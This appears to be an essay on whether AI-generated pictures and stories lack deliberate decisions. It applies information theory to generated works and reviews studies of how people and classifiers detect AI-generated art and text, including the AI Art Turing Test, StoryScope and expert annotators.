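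In "The Reality Effect" (1968), the critic Roland Barthes discusses a room in Gustave Flaubert's story *A Simple Heart* that contains a piano, a heap of boxes and a barometer. The piano suggests a respectable household and the boxes suggest disorder, but Barthes could find no such function for the barometer. He concluded that details like this make a story seem real. Flaubert may therefore have had a reason to include some unimportant object, but that reason would have justified a clock just as well. So although he decided to mention an object, he may not have decided that it should be a barometer.

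This is a problem for the fourth premise, because a generator's defaults can have the same effect. In the generated story about Elias, the exact number of steps makes the lighthouse seem real, much as the barometer does for Flaubert's room, but a reader can't tell from the number whether anyone intended that effect.

### Whether a model can decide

A language model selects one token over others whenever it writes. This selection can be a decision only if the model can have a reason for it connected with the work.

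One answer is that an AI model can sometimes decide a detail. The definition of a decision doesn't require consciousness, and the rhyming experiment by Maar and colleagues resembles the check that separates reasons from habits, since changing the rhyme changed the words before it. An image generator that planned its pictures could similarly turn the man away from the ships because the poster is about leaving. Pueyo thinks current generators don't reason about which elements a picture should contain, but he is sure future ones will.

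The other answer is that only a being with purposes of its own can decide. Hoel summarizes Chiang's view as being that art communicates experiences and intentions, and that AI presumably has neither. On this view, the rhyming experiment shows only that one part of the output depends on another. A thermostat turns on the heating because the room is cold, but we don't think it has decided to keep the family warm. That purpose belongs to whoever set the thermostat, just as a poster's purpose belongs to the person who wrote the prompt.

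Both answers leave a problem for detection. If a model can decide details, the third premise becomes a claim about how often it does, which could be true of one generator and false of another. If a model can never decide, the third premise holds for every generator, but the fourth becomes doubtful, because a man walking away from the ships would look the same whether a model's calculation or an illustrator's decision had turned him that way.

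## Information per detail and how to measure it

Information per detail is how much the audience can learn from a detail about the author's purpose, the subject or the rest of the work. For example, a viewer of the burning-ships poster can ask how much the man's direction reveals about the poster's idea, even without knowing how that direction came about. A picture can be full of detail and still score low on this measure, because most of its detail may be noise. The standard mathematical measure of information also counts noise, so it needs some adapting.

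### Entropy and mutual information

In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon defined the information in an outcome by how improbable it is. An outcome with probability p carries log2(1/p) bits. Heads on a fair coin carries one bit, and a result with a one-in-eight chance carries three. Entropy, written H, is the average information over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to predict.

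By this measure, static holds the most information. If a program tosses a fair coin for each pixel of a 1,000 by 1,000 black-and-white picture, the entropy is a million bits, the maximum for such a picture, but a viewer learns nothing from it about anything beyond the picture itself.

Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another:

I(X;C) = H(X) − H(X|C)

Here H(X|C) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows C. Suppose a picture book is equally likely to end with the dog running away or staying, and the cover shows the dog with or without a leash. If the illustrator always draws the leash when the dog will run away and never when it will stay, the leash carries one bit about the ending. If the illustrator tosses a coin to decide whether to draw it, the leash still has an entropy of one bit, but its mutual information with the ending is zero. If the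 illustrator follows the story nine times out of ten, the leash carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the ending.

This defines information per detail exactly, as the mutual information between a detail and the author's purpose, the subject or the rest of the work. Calculating it is much harder for a real cover than for the example, because somebody would have to know how often the dog would have a leash if the story were different.

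### Noise and structure

Mutual information compares a detail with something else. Another approach divides the description of an object into a general rule and whatever the rule leaves open:

length of description = length of rule + log2(1/P)

where P is the probability that the rule gives to this particular object. The best rule is the one that makes the total shortest. For a frieze with a thousand identical leaves, the rule describes one leaf and the number of copies, and nothing is left over. For static, the rule is very short ("toss a coin for each pixel"), but the remainder is a million bits. A photograph of a cat needs a long rule, covering fur, legs and light, and a long remainder as well. The rule is the structure, and the remainder is the noise.

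*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) adapts this division to observers with limited computing power. It defines "epiplexity" as the length of the rule in the shortest description that a program can use within a fixed time. In one example, animal pictures with shuffled pixels have high entropy, but a neural network can learn almost nothing from them. The time limit matters because some short programs produce numbers that look random to anyone without the secret key, even though an observer with unlimited time could find the program.

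Researchers can't yet measure the epiplexity of a single poster, because they estimate it by training a network on a whole dataset. Epiplexity also doesn't distinguish the author's structure from anyone else's. In a generated picture of a dog, the legs join the body and the fur follows its shape, because the generator learned these regularities from other people's pictures.

### A limit set by the prompt

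For a generated work, there is a limit on how much the audience can learn about the author. Let C be the author's context, meaning the author's situation, knowledge and purpose. Let U be the prompt and any selections the user makes, and X the finished work. If C can affect X only through U, then

I(X;C) ≤ I(U;C) ≤ H(U)

The first step is called the data processing inequality. A photocopy of a letter can't contain more information about the writer than the letter does, and a picture made from a prompt can't contain more information about the user than the prompt does. The second step holds because the prompt's information about the user can't exceed the total information in the prompt.

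A diffusion model starts from random noise that is unrelated to the author's context, so the details that depend on that noise add no information about the author. Using a language model to expand six words into a dense caption doesn't add any either.

When a user selects from several generated pictures, the middle term of the inequality has to be calculated for somebody who knows which pictures were on offer. Suppose a generator offers two pictures in random order, one with a leash and one without, and the user picks the one that suits the story. Because the order is random, that person learns nothing about the ending from knowing only that the user clicked on the first picture, but learns one bit from seeing the chosen picture. The outer limit, H(U), holds whether or not the person knows the options. Choosing one picture out of 300 adds at most log2 300, or 8.2 bits.

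The limit applies only to information about the author. A child can learn what a golden retriever looks like from a generated picture, because that information comes from the training data. The limit also assumes an audience that could work out everything that follows from the prompt. Finzi and colleagues argue that real observers can gain information from computation, citing AlphaZero, which learned superhuman play from little more than the rules of the game. A generator might work out a consequence of a novelist's instructions that readers would have missed.

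The same inequality holds for a painter, whose U includes every brushstroke. That limit is so high that it rules out almost nothing, and it doesn't show how many of the strokes had anything to do with the painter's purpose. (A longer prompt with more of the author's context raises the limit for generated works too.)

### The bits in two illustrations

*Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, estimates how much information users put into AI-generated pictures. "Slop" is a common word for careless generated work. In one example, a careless blogger types one to three words and uses the first picture generated. This adds under 10 bits, because people use only a few obvious phrases for such pictures, and English this predictable may carry less than half a bit per character.

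Branwen's own example is a picture for a website's error page, made with Midjourney to accompany the quotation "The Great Work goes on". It shows a staring eye in a jar within a damaged alchemist's circle. The eye alludes to a character in the series *Fullmetal Alchemist* that escapes from its makers, and through it to researchers trying to build artificial general intelligence. Branwen's total is under 65 bits:

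| Choice | Basis | Branwen's limit (bits) | Recalculated (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal taste profile | log2 of 9,000 ratings | 13 | 13.1 |
| Style reference | one of up to 1,000 | 9 | 10.0 |
| Prompt | 40 characters at 0.5 bits | 20 | 20 |
| Selection | 10 rounds, best of four | 20 | 20 |
| Erasing a part to regenerate it | one ninth of the picture | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Type of enlargement | one of two | 1 | 1 |
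| Total | | 65 | 67 |

The arithmetic errors hardly change the total. (The 2.1 is close to the natural logarithm of 9, so Branwen may have used the wrong base.) The taste profile is a bigger problem. Picking one item out of 9,000 takes about 13 bits, but Branwen made 9,000 ratings. If each was a choice between two pictures, together they could carry up to 9,000 bits. The true figure must be far lower, since someone's later ratings are largely predictable from the earlier ones, but it could still exceed 13. The ratings also describe Branwen's taste in general and reveal little about why this picture contains an eye.

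Some of the other bits have little to do with the picture's purpose either. Branwen estimates that rejecting a picture with badly mangled hands takes a quarter of a bit, but almost any user would have rejected it. Such choices increase H(U) but add little to I(U;C). A generator that made fewer mistakes would let the user select more for meaning.

By this count, the laboured picture contains about six times the information of the careless one, though Branwen thinks it took closer to a hundred times the effort. Like Chiang's count of choices, the total measures how much the user specified, which is only an upper limit on what a viewer could learn about the user's purpose.

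### When one detail predicts another

Branwen also suggests a test that doesn't need a record of the prompt, which is whether studying some details of a picture helps a viewer predict others. The details of a careless picture are meaningless and don't help to predict each other, so once a viewer has guessed the prompt, such as "a happy dog", there is nothing more to learn. In a good picture, two details have mutual information beyond what the obvious description implies.

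Branwen's illustration for Gene Wolfe's story "Suzanne Delage" shows how this might work. On Branwen's reading, the story is secretly about a vampire who has taken over a New England town. The picture shows children skating on a frozen river at sunset, with a Protestant church behind them, in the style of a German Expressionist print. The style alludes to the vampire film *Nosferatu*, and the church suggests that the town lacks Catholic protection. The red sunset suggests blood, and it sets the scene at a time when a vampire may be near but there is still enough light to skate. A viewer who recognises the allusion to the film has a reason to expect the sunset, while a viewer told only that the picture shows "children skating near a church" does not.

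Few viewers are likely to follow such a chain. Branwen admits that most readers won't make all the connections in the picture of the eye, but thinks they can sense that there is more to find. Another weakness of the skating picture is that it isn't clear the children are skating.

Details can also predict each other for reasons unrelated to purpose, as wet shoelaces and a puddle do in a street photograph. As generators become better at keeping light, weather and clothing consistent, their pictures will pass a simple version of this test. A stricter version would have to count only what a viewer could not predict from ordinary knowledge of the world.

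The essay proposes a survey in which people would rate pictures from different stages of the process, alongside the articles they illustrate. If Branwen is right, satisfaction should rise with the number of bits added. The essay gives no survey results.

### How much of a text came from the prompt

Measuring information is easier with text, because a language model can assign a probability to any passage. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, use this to estimate how much of a generated text's information came from the user:

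human contribution = (I(y) − I(y|x)) / I(y)

I(y) is the information in text y, calculated from its probability without the prompt, and I(y|x) is the information that remains once the model has prompt x. If a story contains 400 bits without the prompt and 300 with it, the user contributed 25% of the information.

Models received either a complete human text to polish, a summary, a title or just a subject. The less the prompt contained, the lower the scores were. In 1,500 pairs of texts whose scores differed by more than 0.1, the measure agreed with human annotators 96% of the time about which text had the larger human contribution. Pairs with closer scores were excluded.

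This is the nearest existing measure to the inequality, but it counts only what the prompt contributes and leaves out the author's purpose. A user who pastes in ten random names will score higher if the names appear in the story, even if the user had no reason for any of them. A user who reads fifty versions and keeps the best gets no credit for choosing. Xie and colleagues caution that contributing information is not the same as creativity, and that selection can matter too.

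They also developed a version for texts whose prompt is unknown. It assumes that any plausible prompt would have made the text fairly likely, which puts a ceiling on I(y|x). Any information in the text above that ceiling is the minimum a person must have contributed. This version agreed with the annotators 93% of the time. However, because the ceiling is fixed, the score depends on how surprising the text is. As with perplexity, a deliberate but predictable phrase does not raise the score.

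### Density as readers judge it

In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 specialists in writing, language technology and related fields what makes a text slop. Five mentioned low density, meaning little content for the length, and nine mentioned irrelevance. Three professional copy-editors then marked these and other faults in news articles and answers to search queries.

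The first of the researchers' two automatic measures of density is token entropy, which they calculated with GPT-2. They interpret a higher average as lower density. *Time Series, Vision, and Language* (2026), a study of image captions, assumes the opposite, that specific content is harder to predict and so has higher surprisal (the log2(1/p) of each token). Neither interpretation can be right for every text, because precise facts and nonsense are both hard to predict.

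The second measure, idea density, is the number of verbs, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions and conjunctions, after some adjustments, divided by the number of words. Before adjustments, "The man walked the dog" scores one in five, or 0.2. "The tired old man slowly walked the small dog" scores five in nine, or 0.56. The added adjectives and adverb raise the score whether or not anybody had a reason for including them.

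The editors' agreement on density was 0.55 on the AC1 scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. That is above the researchers' threshold for reliability, but Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance differently, gives only 0.17. Two editors rarely marked low density and agreed almost perfectly, at 0.94. The third marked it much more often and agreed with the others at only 0.23 and 0.30. The editors agreed even less on whether a whole text was slop, with AC1 values between 0.07 and 0.21.

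Low density was nevertheless one of the strongest predictors of that overall verdict. The automatic measures predicted it less well. The best result across both kinds of text, an AUROC of 0.68, came from grammatical features such as the depth of sentence structure, not from the density measures. GPT-5, given the same guide as the editors, called 8% of the texts slop, while people called about a third slop. Its agreement with them was close to zero (kappa = 0.01). Newer models might do better, but the editors' disagreement with one another limits how closely any model can match them.

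A perfect score on this task wouldn't show whether a person or an AI wrote the text. The guide told the editors that AI-written text is not automatically slop and that human writing can be slop too. The study therefore measures how readers perceive a text. This might help explain why they suspect it, but a dull press release could get the same marks whether a person or an AI wrote it.

### Evenness and dimension

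Some detectors use measures that sound closer to information per detail. According to the uniform information density hypothesis in linguistics, speakers spread information evenly through what they say. *GPT-who* (Venkatraman, Uchendu and Lee, 2023) presents a detector based on this hypothesis. The detector uses GPT-2 XL to calculate the surprisal of each token, then computes the average and variance of surprisal and how much it changes from one token to the next.

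For example, three four-token phrases might have surprisals of (2, 2, 2, 2), (0, 4, 0, 4) and (0, 0, 4, 4). Each phrase averages 2. The variance is 0 for the first phrase and 4 for the other two, and the average change between neighbouring tokens is 0, 4 and 1.33 respectively. The program also finds the 20-token stretches where surprisal is most and least even, and a simple classifier combines all these numbers.

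Information was spread less evenly in human text than in generated text, which seems to contradict the hypothesis. Venkatraman and colleagues suggest that GPT-2's predictions may be a poor substitute for a person's expectations. The detector reached an average F1 of 0.88 on news articles from 19 early generators, but only 0.65 without the most and least even stretches. On another collection, with generators not in its training data, it scored 0.74.

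*Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) argues that averages and variances miss how surprisal develops through a text. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports that existing detectors that need no training examples do much worse when the generator follows a task instruction than when it continues a passage. The wording of a request can evidently change the traces these detectors measure a great deal.

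Another group of detectors measures intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which a set of points varies. A tangled thread has a dimension of one even though it occupies three-dimensional space. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts* (Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to turn every token of a text into a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The method then connects samples of n points by the shortest network of lines. The total length of the network grows roughly as n to the power (d − 1)/d, where d is the dimension. If quadrupling the number of points doubles the length, the power is 1/2 and the dimension is 2.

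In their tests, human texts had a dimension of about 9, and generated texts were about 1.5 lower. *Robust AI-Generated Text Detection by Restricted Embeddings* (2024) later found that text from an older GPT-3.5 model had a lower dimension than human text, but text from GPT-4o had a higher one. Genre also has a large effect. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues, 2025) measured about 8 for scientific prose and 10.5 for fiction and opinion, a larger difference than the original one between human and generated text.

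Evenness is calculated from the probabilities of tokens, whereas dimension is calculated from the positions of points. Pedashenko and colleagues found that dimension was essentially uncorrelated with average surprisal once they accounted for text length. They did not test GPT-who's measures of unevenness, which might still be related to dimension.

Uneven surprisal and high intrinsic dimension are statistical traces, because neither requires a text to be meaningful. Inserting a random word into a predictable sentence makes its surprisal less even. Tulchinskii and colleagues found the highest dimension in texts made of completely random tokens. Pedashenko and colleagues found that changes that destroyed a text's meaning but kept its pattern of repetition had little effect on its dimension.

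### What can be measured today

With a full record of prompts and selections, which unlabelled works lack, researchers can put an upper limit on how much a generated picture reveals about its author. For text, Xie and colleagues' method can also estimate how much the prompt contributed.

To measure the information in a detail, a detector would have to compare how likely the detail is given the author's purpose with how likely it is when the purpose isn't known. Suppose the man walks away from the ships in 30% of all posters about Cortés, but in 90% of those meant to show that there was no way back. His direction then carries log2(0.9/0.3), or 1.6 bits, in favour of that purpose. A capable model might supply rough probabilities, but none of the measures above includes this comparison.

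It also requires knowing the work's purpose. An editor who commissioned the poster knows much of it, but someone who finds the poster online has to guess, and can usually imagine a purpose that would suit any detail. People can still make the comparison roughly, without numbers, by asking whether a detail fits what the work seems to be for.

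## Can people and classifiers recognise missing decisions?

Judging whether details fit a picture's purpose may not help people tell generated pictures from human-made ones. In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander tested how well people can tell the two apart without obvious glitches to help them.

### The AI Art Turing Test

In a test reported in Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?*, Alexander asked his readers whether a person or an AI had made each of 50 pictures. Of these, 24 were human works, ranging from Renaissance paintings to digital illustrations, and 26 were AI-generated. Alexander rejected generated pictures with garbled text, misshapen hands or similar faults. He also left out most pictures in the familiar style of OpenAI's DALL-E, and human works with features that generators of the time could not produce, such as readable writing or wrestling poses. These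 exclusions made the test harder than judging pictures in everyday life.

About 11,000 people took part. The median score was 30 pictures out of 50 (60%), when guessing would give 25. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed all 11,123 responses. On average, participants recognised 58% of the generated pictures and mistook 37% of the others for generated ones.

Professional artists averaged 66% correct, people who hated AI art 64%, and professional artists who hated AI art 68%. Alexander suggests that some people may hate AI art because they notice small faults as an artist would. The advantage is only about three or four pictures out of fifty. Knowing how generators behave may help as much as training in art, since people who regularly made or critiqued AI images averaged 65% in Chen and colleagues' analysis.

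Participants also relied heavily on style, although Alexander had warned them not to. He calculated that, in an evenly split set, they would have called 75% of the nineteenth-century-style pictures human but only 31% of the digital ones. Even so, based on the shares in Chen and colleagues' data, someone who gave the majority's answer for every picture would have scored about 67%. Artists may therefore have had similar instincts to everyone else but followed them more consistently.

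### Five scores of 49 out of 50

Five people got 49 of the 50 pictures right. Someone guessing at random has a 51/2⁵⁰ chance of getting at least 49 right, since there is one way to get all 50 right and 50 ways to miss exactly one. If 11,123 people guessed at random, the chance that at least one of them would score that high is about one in two billion.

Most participants were slightly better than guessers, so a fairer calculation gives everyone the 68% accuracy of the best group. The expected number of people with at least 49 correct answers is then

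11,123 × (0.68⁵⁰ + 50 × 0.68⁴⁹ × 0.32) ≈ 0.001

Luck therefore can't explain the five scores. These people may have been unusually good at spotting details that had no reason behind them, but there are other explanations.

Participants may have identified some human works correctly because they recognised the pictures, which included paintings by Gauguin, Klee and Basquiat. Of the 9,152 people in Chen and colleagues' main analysis, just over half (4,704) said they had seen none of the pictures before. Some participants identified one illustration as human because its uniforms had accurate symbols from the game Warhammer. Memory can also mislead people, as when a commenter on Astral Codex Ten marked a generated café scene as human because it looked so much like a Van Gogh.

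The five may also have looked the pictures up, read a discussion of the test beforehand or taken it more than once. The public data don't identify participants, so nobody can check. They may also have learned to recognise particular makers' work, since two hobbyists supplied 17 of the 26 generated pictures. Testing the same five people on new pictures by other makers would help separate these explanations.

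### The painted gate

Before publishing the test, Alexander tried an early version on a friend who makes digital art under the name Ilzo. She recognised generated pictures that he thought were well disguised. One was a ruined gateway, painted red and blue, by the AI artist Piotr Binkowski. Alexander especially liked it, so he demanded an explanation.

Ilzo answered that in real pictures "the details have logic to them", but the gate's did not. The patchy paint suggests age, but it isn't clear what the gate looked like when new. The ornaments don't resemble anything, even allowing for wear. The discs on the left, centre and right seem meant to match but differ in size and colour. The left column contains a sort of door under a massive lintel, while the right column has two and a half arches that trail off.

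She contrasted this with how people get vague when "they don't know what all the details should be". A painter who hasn't worked out the carving on a column can suggest it with a few blurred strokes, so viewers aren't tempted to look closer. The generator drew everything sharply, but viewers who look closer find nothing. Seeing one disc or column doesn't help them predict the next.

Some of her complaints are about errors. Arches that stop halfway are close to a glitch, and a generator that was better at architecture might finish them. The door is a better example of a missing decision, because a gate could have a door in one column, but nothing else in the picture explains it.

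Ilzo gave this explanation after judging the picture, so it doesn't show how she recognised it. She might have noticed the colours or lighting in the first second and found the faults in the architecture when Alexander asked. An experimenter could test this by giving both columns the same door and arches, leaving the colours and texture unchanged, and seeing whether artists still recognised the picture as generated.

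Alexander also doesn't say how many human pictures Ilzo mistook for AI. People who look for incoherent details can find them in human work too. Several participants protested that Savoldo's sixteenth-century *The Mourning of Christ* must be AI-generated because the anatomy was so wrong. About 60% thought Ingres's *The Apotheosis of Homer* was AI-generated. The Greek lettering on its temple looks like gibberish to an English reader. Ingres chose the letters because they spell Homer's name, but viewers needed to know some Greek to see that.

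The gate was also the easiest generated picture in the test to identify. Only 9% of participants thought a person had made it. The other 91% may not have seen what Ilzo saw. Many viewers probably distrusted any digital fantasy scene, since 84% also wrongly called a human artist's digital picture of a giant ship AI-generated.

Generated Impressionist-style pictures passed as human work much more often. For example, 84% of participants thought a person had made one of them, a Paris street scene. This fits Ilzo's point about vagueness, since loose brushwork leaves fewer sharp details for a viewer to question. However, participants tended to attribute anything that looked like an old painting to a human, so the result is weak evidence for her explanation.

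Readers who looked closely still found oddities. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten noticed that the Paris scene has traffic on the left and a London-style red bus. Another described a generated mother whose elaborate earring clashes with her peasant-style headscarf. The bus is a historical error, but the earring is more like Ilzo's door. A painter might have a reason to give a peasant expensive jewellery, but the commenter could not find one in the picture.

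### What participants looked for

In Chen and colleagues' data, few people claimed to judge pictures as Ilzo did. Participants named one main strategy after the test. Those who looked for small errors and those who looked for telltale textures both averaged 62%. Those who considered which themes a human would paint and those who assumed that good or creative art was human both averaged 59%. The survey didn't test Ilzo's method directly, because checking whether the details fitted together wasn't one of the options.

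Participants could also explain their answers for six of the pictures. Words such as "intentional", "deliberate" and "thoughtful" appeared in 2.9% of the 49,268 explanations. When participants used these words, they judged the picture to be human-made 68% of the time, compared with 50% across all explanations. The researchers did not report whether those judgements were more accurate. Their keyword search would also miss explanations that described a missing reason in other words.

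People may also sense an intention behind a picture because they like it. Participants judged their favourite picture to be human-made 77% of the time, while other people judged the same pictures human-made 55% of the time. The effect was equally strong for generated favourites, which participants were about 21 percentage points less likely to recognise as generated than other generated pictures. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may take enjoyment as evidence of a human maker, enjoy a picture more because they think a human made it, or see an intention in it that affects both judgements. In any of these cases, a strong impression of purpose could make viewers more confident without making them more accurate.

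### Artists as judges

Ha and colleagues tested both people and software, with better controls against recognition. They obtained the human works from 53 artists, cropped out signatures and used a captioning program to turn some of the works into prompts, so that the generated pictures had similar subjects and styles. Each participant judged 20 pictures, and the researchers discarded answers about any picture the participant had seen before.

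The participants were 177 people from a crowdsourcing site, 3,803 professional artists who volunteered through social media, and 13 professional artists with experience identifying AI pictures.

| Group in Ha and colleagues | Accuracy | Human works called AI | Generated works called human |
|---|---|---|---|
| General users | 59% | 41% | 41% |
| Professional artists | 75% | 24% | 25% |
| Experienced experts | 83% | 21% | 15% |

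These figures leave out "not sure" answers, which probably makes every group look somewhat better. The ranking of the groups is still clear, and is unlikely to be due to people recognising the pictures. *Judging AI-generated paintings* also reports significant differences between people with different art-education backgrounds.

Professional artists outscored general users by about 16 percentage points in this study, but outscored the average participant in Alexander's test by only about 6. One likely reason for the larger gap is that Ha and colleagues did not remove pictures with glitches. When asked what gave anime pictures away, artists most often mentioned hands, hair, details, eyes and lines. They did best on cartoons and fantasy art, at about 82%, and worst on oil and acrylic paintings, at 66%.

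The 13 experts described generated fantasy art as too clean and too evenly detailed, with nonsensical design elements, and said that human fantasy art contains original armour or jewellery. The researchers also showed them six generated pictures that had fooled many professional artists and asked how they would identify them. The researchers grouped some answers under "intentionality in details", but the examples are mostly errors, such as light that reflects differently in a woman's two eyes and some of her hair flowing the wrong way. Other answers drew on knowledge of materials. In one supposed watercolour, for example, white quills lie on top of a dark area, which transparent paint can't produce.

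As with Ilzo, these explanations don't show how the experts usually judge pictures, because they already knew that all six were generated. Their mistakes may be more informative. An artist who hasn't thought about a detail can leave the same evidence as a generator. In a human painting of a moonlit bedroom, for example, the window latch's shadow is slightly out of line with the latch. Experts took this as a sign of AI and later put it down to the artist's inattention.

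The study shows that experienced artists can recognise many generated pictures, but it doesn't separate missing decisions from errors and unusual technique. Many of the errors artists noticed have also become rarer since early 2024.

### StoryScope's questions about plot

Researchers can separate narrative choices from wording more easily in fiction, because a story's events can stay the same when its wording changes. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a classifier could recognise AI-generated stories from narrative choices alone, such as the order of events or the number of subplots.

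The study began with 10,272 published short stories by human authors. A language model read each one and wrote a prompt that could have led to it. Five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5) then wrote a story from every prompt, apart from 24 refusals. The human and AI stories together numbered 61,608 and averaged about 4,750 words.

To decide what to measure, the researchers set aside 100 prompts and had GPT-5.1 summarise each prompt's six stories as structured lists of characters, causes, settings and so on. GPT-5.1 then compared the summaries, without being told who had written which story, and proposed multiple-choice questions that might distinguish the writers. After merging near-duplicates, the researchers had 304 questions, which they call features. One is whether the narrator comments on the story's theme, and another is how often the story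 jumps in time.

The researchers then used Gemini 3 Flash to answer all 304 questions about every story. They removed 47 questions that depended on style, such as sentence rhythm, and trained a classifier on the answers to the remaining 257. They tested it on stories from 1,377 prompts not used in training.

The narrative classifier reached a macro-F1 of 93.2%. Adding the style questions raised this to 96.0%, while the style questions alone gave 85.8%. The published scores imply that the narrative classifier missed about 2% of generated stories and wrongly flagged about 11% of human-written ones. This is far better than chance, but a publisher couldn't safely use it to reject manuscripts.

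Several of the largest differences concern how much a story explains and how simply it is built.

| Choice in Russell and colleagues' stories | Human | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Mainly vague allusions to other works | 50% | 72% |
| Names other works explicitly | 47% | 24% |
| Shows emotion mainly through the body | 38% | 81% |
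| Treats the protagonist's choices as morally mixed | 59% | 38% |
| Jumps in time (scale of 1 to 5) | 2.40 | 2.12 |

A generated story about grief might describe a tightening chest and end with the narrator stating what the character has learned. A human author is more likely to write that the character was afraid, name the book on the bedside table and leave the lesson out. Human stories also move around in time slightly more. No single choice is enough to identify a generated story. For example, more than half of the human stories also had no subplots.

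The researchers then tested whether editing the style would hide these patterns. They had Gemini remove clichés, redundant explanations, overwritten passages and similar faults from 278 of its own stories. The macro-F1 was 93.9% on the edited stories, compared with 95.5% on the originals, so the editing had left the narrative choices almost entirely intact.

### How much the StoryScope result shows

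The prompts may have caused some of the differences, because each was only a short description of a finished human story. Suppose an author wrote about a widow selling her house, with a subplot about two feuding neighbours, and the prompt mentioned only the widow. The generated stories would probably lack a subplot, but the human author wasn't writing from that prompt. It would be fairer to compare the generated stories with stories that people wrote from the same prompts.

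The age of the human stories may matter too, since the collection includes works by Poe, Dickens and Conan Doyle. The human writers addressed the reader directly more often than the models did, which may partly reflect nineteenth-century habits. The human writers had probably also worked with editors, while the models produced first drafts.

Another weakness is that a language model, Gemini, supplied all the answers. As a check, two people answered 240 of the questions about 12 stories. Their chance-corrected agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.91 and 0.77 with Gemini and 0.74 with each other, so Gemini was about as reliable as a person on this small sample. But Gemini read each story in full rather than in summary, so the wording may have influenced its answers about the plot. For example, a solemn sentence may make a reader more inclined to say that the story has a moral.

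The editing test only partly rules this out. It covered one generator, which also did the rewriting, so habits of wording that the edits did not target could have remained. A stronger test would use a model fine-tuned on an author's books, because Pangram can miss nearly all of such a model's passages.

Length and copying are less of a concern. Human stories were longer on average, but the classifier did equally well on a sample matched for length. Its score also hardly changed when Russell and colleagues removed prompts where a model had copied noticeable stretches of the original story.

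Classifiers that used the raw text did much better than the narrative classifier. ModernBERT, a language model trained on the labelled stories, reached a macro-F1 of 99.9% using only the first 512 tokens of each. A program that mainly counted words and word pairs reached 99.7%. Wording is therefore the better evidence for someone who only wants to catch text from these five models. StoryScope studies what remains when the wording is set aside, which the researchers expect to last longer as models change.

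### Missing decisions or typical ones

StoryScope records narrative choices without assessing whether anyone had a reason for them. For example, it records that a story has no subplots, but not whether one would have improved it. An author might decide to tell a child's story strictly in order because the child doesn't yet understand how the past explains the present. The classifier would still count that decision as a small sign of AI.

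A preference for tidy plots is a statistical trace, like the overuse of the name Elias. The classifier can use it only because it was trained on thousands of other stories.

Human stories were more varied, which could be indirect evidence of decisions. If authors fit their choices to each story's purpose, different purposes should lead to different choices. Russell and colleagues compared each story's features with those of similar stories. Each prompt had six versions, one human and five generated, and the human version was the most unusual for 58% of prompts. If all six writers were equally unusual, the figure would be about 17%. But the human stories came from many authors and the generated ones from only five models. Many people with fixed habits would also produce a varied collection, even if none of them thought about a particular choice.

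One result goes against the simple version of the theory that generated details serve no purpose. When the model rated how well subplots and flourishes served the central theme, generated stories averaged 4.74 out of 5 and human stories 4.41. Generated stories also more often used settings to reflect a character's feelings.

A detail can fit a story's theme and still tell the reader little. If a narrator says that a widow is grieving, then describes her chest tightening and rain running down the window, the rain fits the theme but adds almost nothing new. A named book on her table might fit the theme less obviously but reveal more about her. Recognising generated fiction by its missing decisions might therefore require asking what a detail adds, as well as whether it fits. None of StoryScope's main features directly measures what a detail adds.

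### Readers with experience of AI writing

Some people recognise generated text very reliably. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to judge English non-fiction articles of under a thousand words. The human articles came from publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. For each human article, a language model wrote another with the same title and subtitle.

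Four of the annotators rarely used language models or did not use them for writing. They caught 57% of the generated articles but also flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. Five others often used models for writing tasks such as editing. In the first round, they caught 93% of the generated articles and flagged about 4% of the human ones. The researchers found the first of these five by chance, then recruited four more people with similar experience. Those four also did well, which makes a fluke less likely, although five people is a small group.

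The five experts judged 300 articles in total, half of them generated. The generated articles included text by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering. For some articles, the researchers had a program paraphrase the text or gave o1-pro a list of the experts' own clues to avoid. The experts' majority vote was wrong about only one article.

Most of the clues the experts mentioned concerned language. Vocabulary came up in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36% and grammar or punctuation in 25%. Originality came up in 24% and the quality of quotations in 22%. They noticed, for example, that supposed interviewees all spoke in the same style as the article. People with less experience often used the wrong clues. They took any unusual word as a sign of AI, while the experts knew which words the models overused.

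The five experts had different methods, which gives a rough comparison of clues.

| Expert in Russell and colleagues (2025) | Particular focus | AI articles caught | Human articles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Names typical of AI text | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| 2 | AI vocabulary, grammar, groups of three | 88.0% | 12.0% |
| 3 | Grammar, groups of three, later informality | 59.3% | 2.0% |
| 4 | Flow, specific details, the motivation behind the article | 97.3% | 6.0% |
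| 5 | Whether quotations sound natural | 93.3% | 1.3% |

Expert 4 came closest to looking for missing decisions and caught more generated articles than any other expert. Expert 4 recognised all 60 o1-pro articles, including those written to avoid known clues, and flagged none of the human articles in those rounds. Expert 3 had done well on earlier models but caught only 17% of the ordinary o1-pro articles and none of those written to avoid known clues, mainly because Expert 3 took contractions and slang as signs of human writing.

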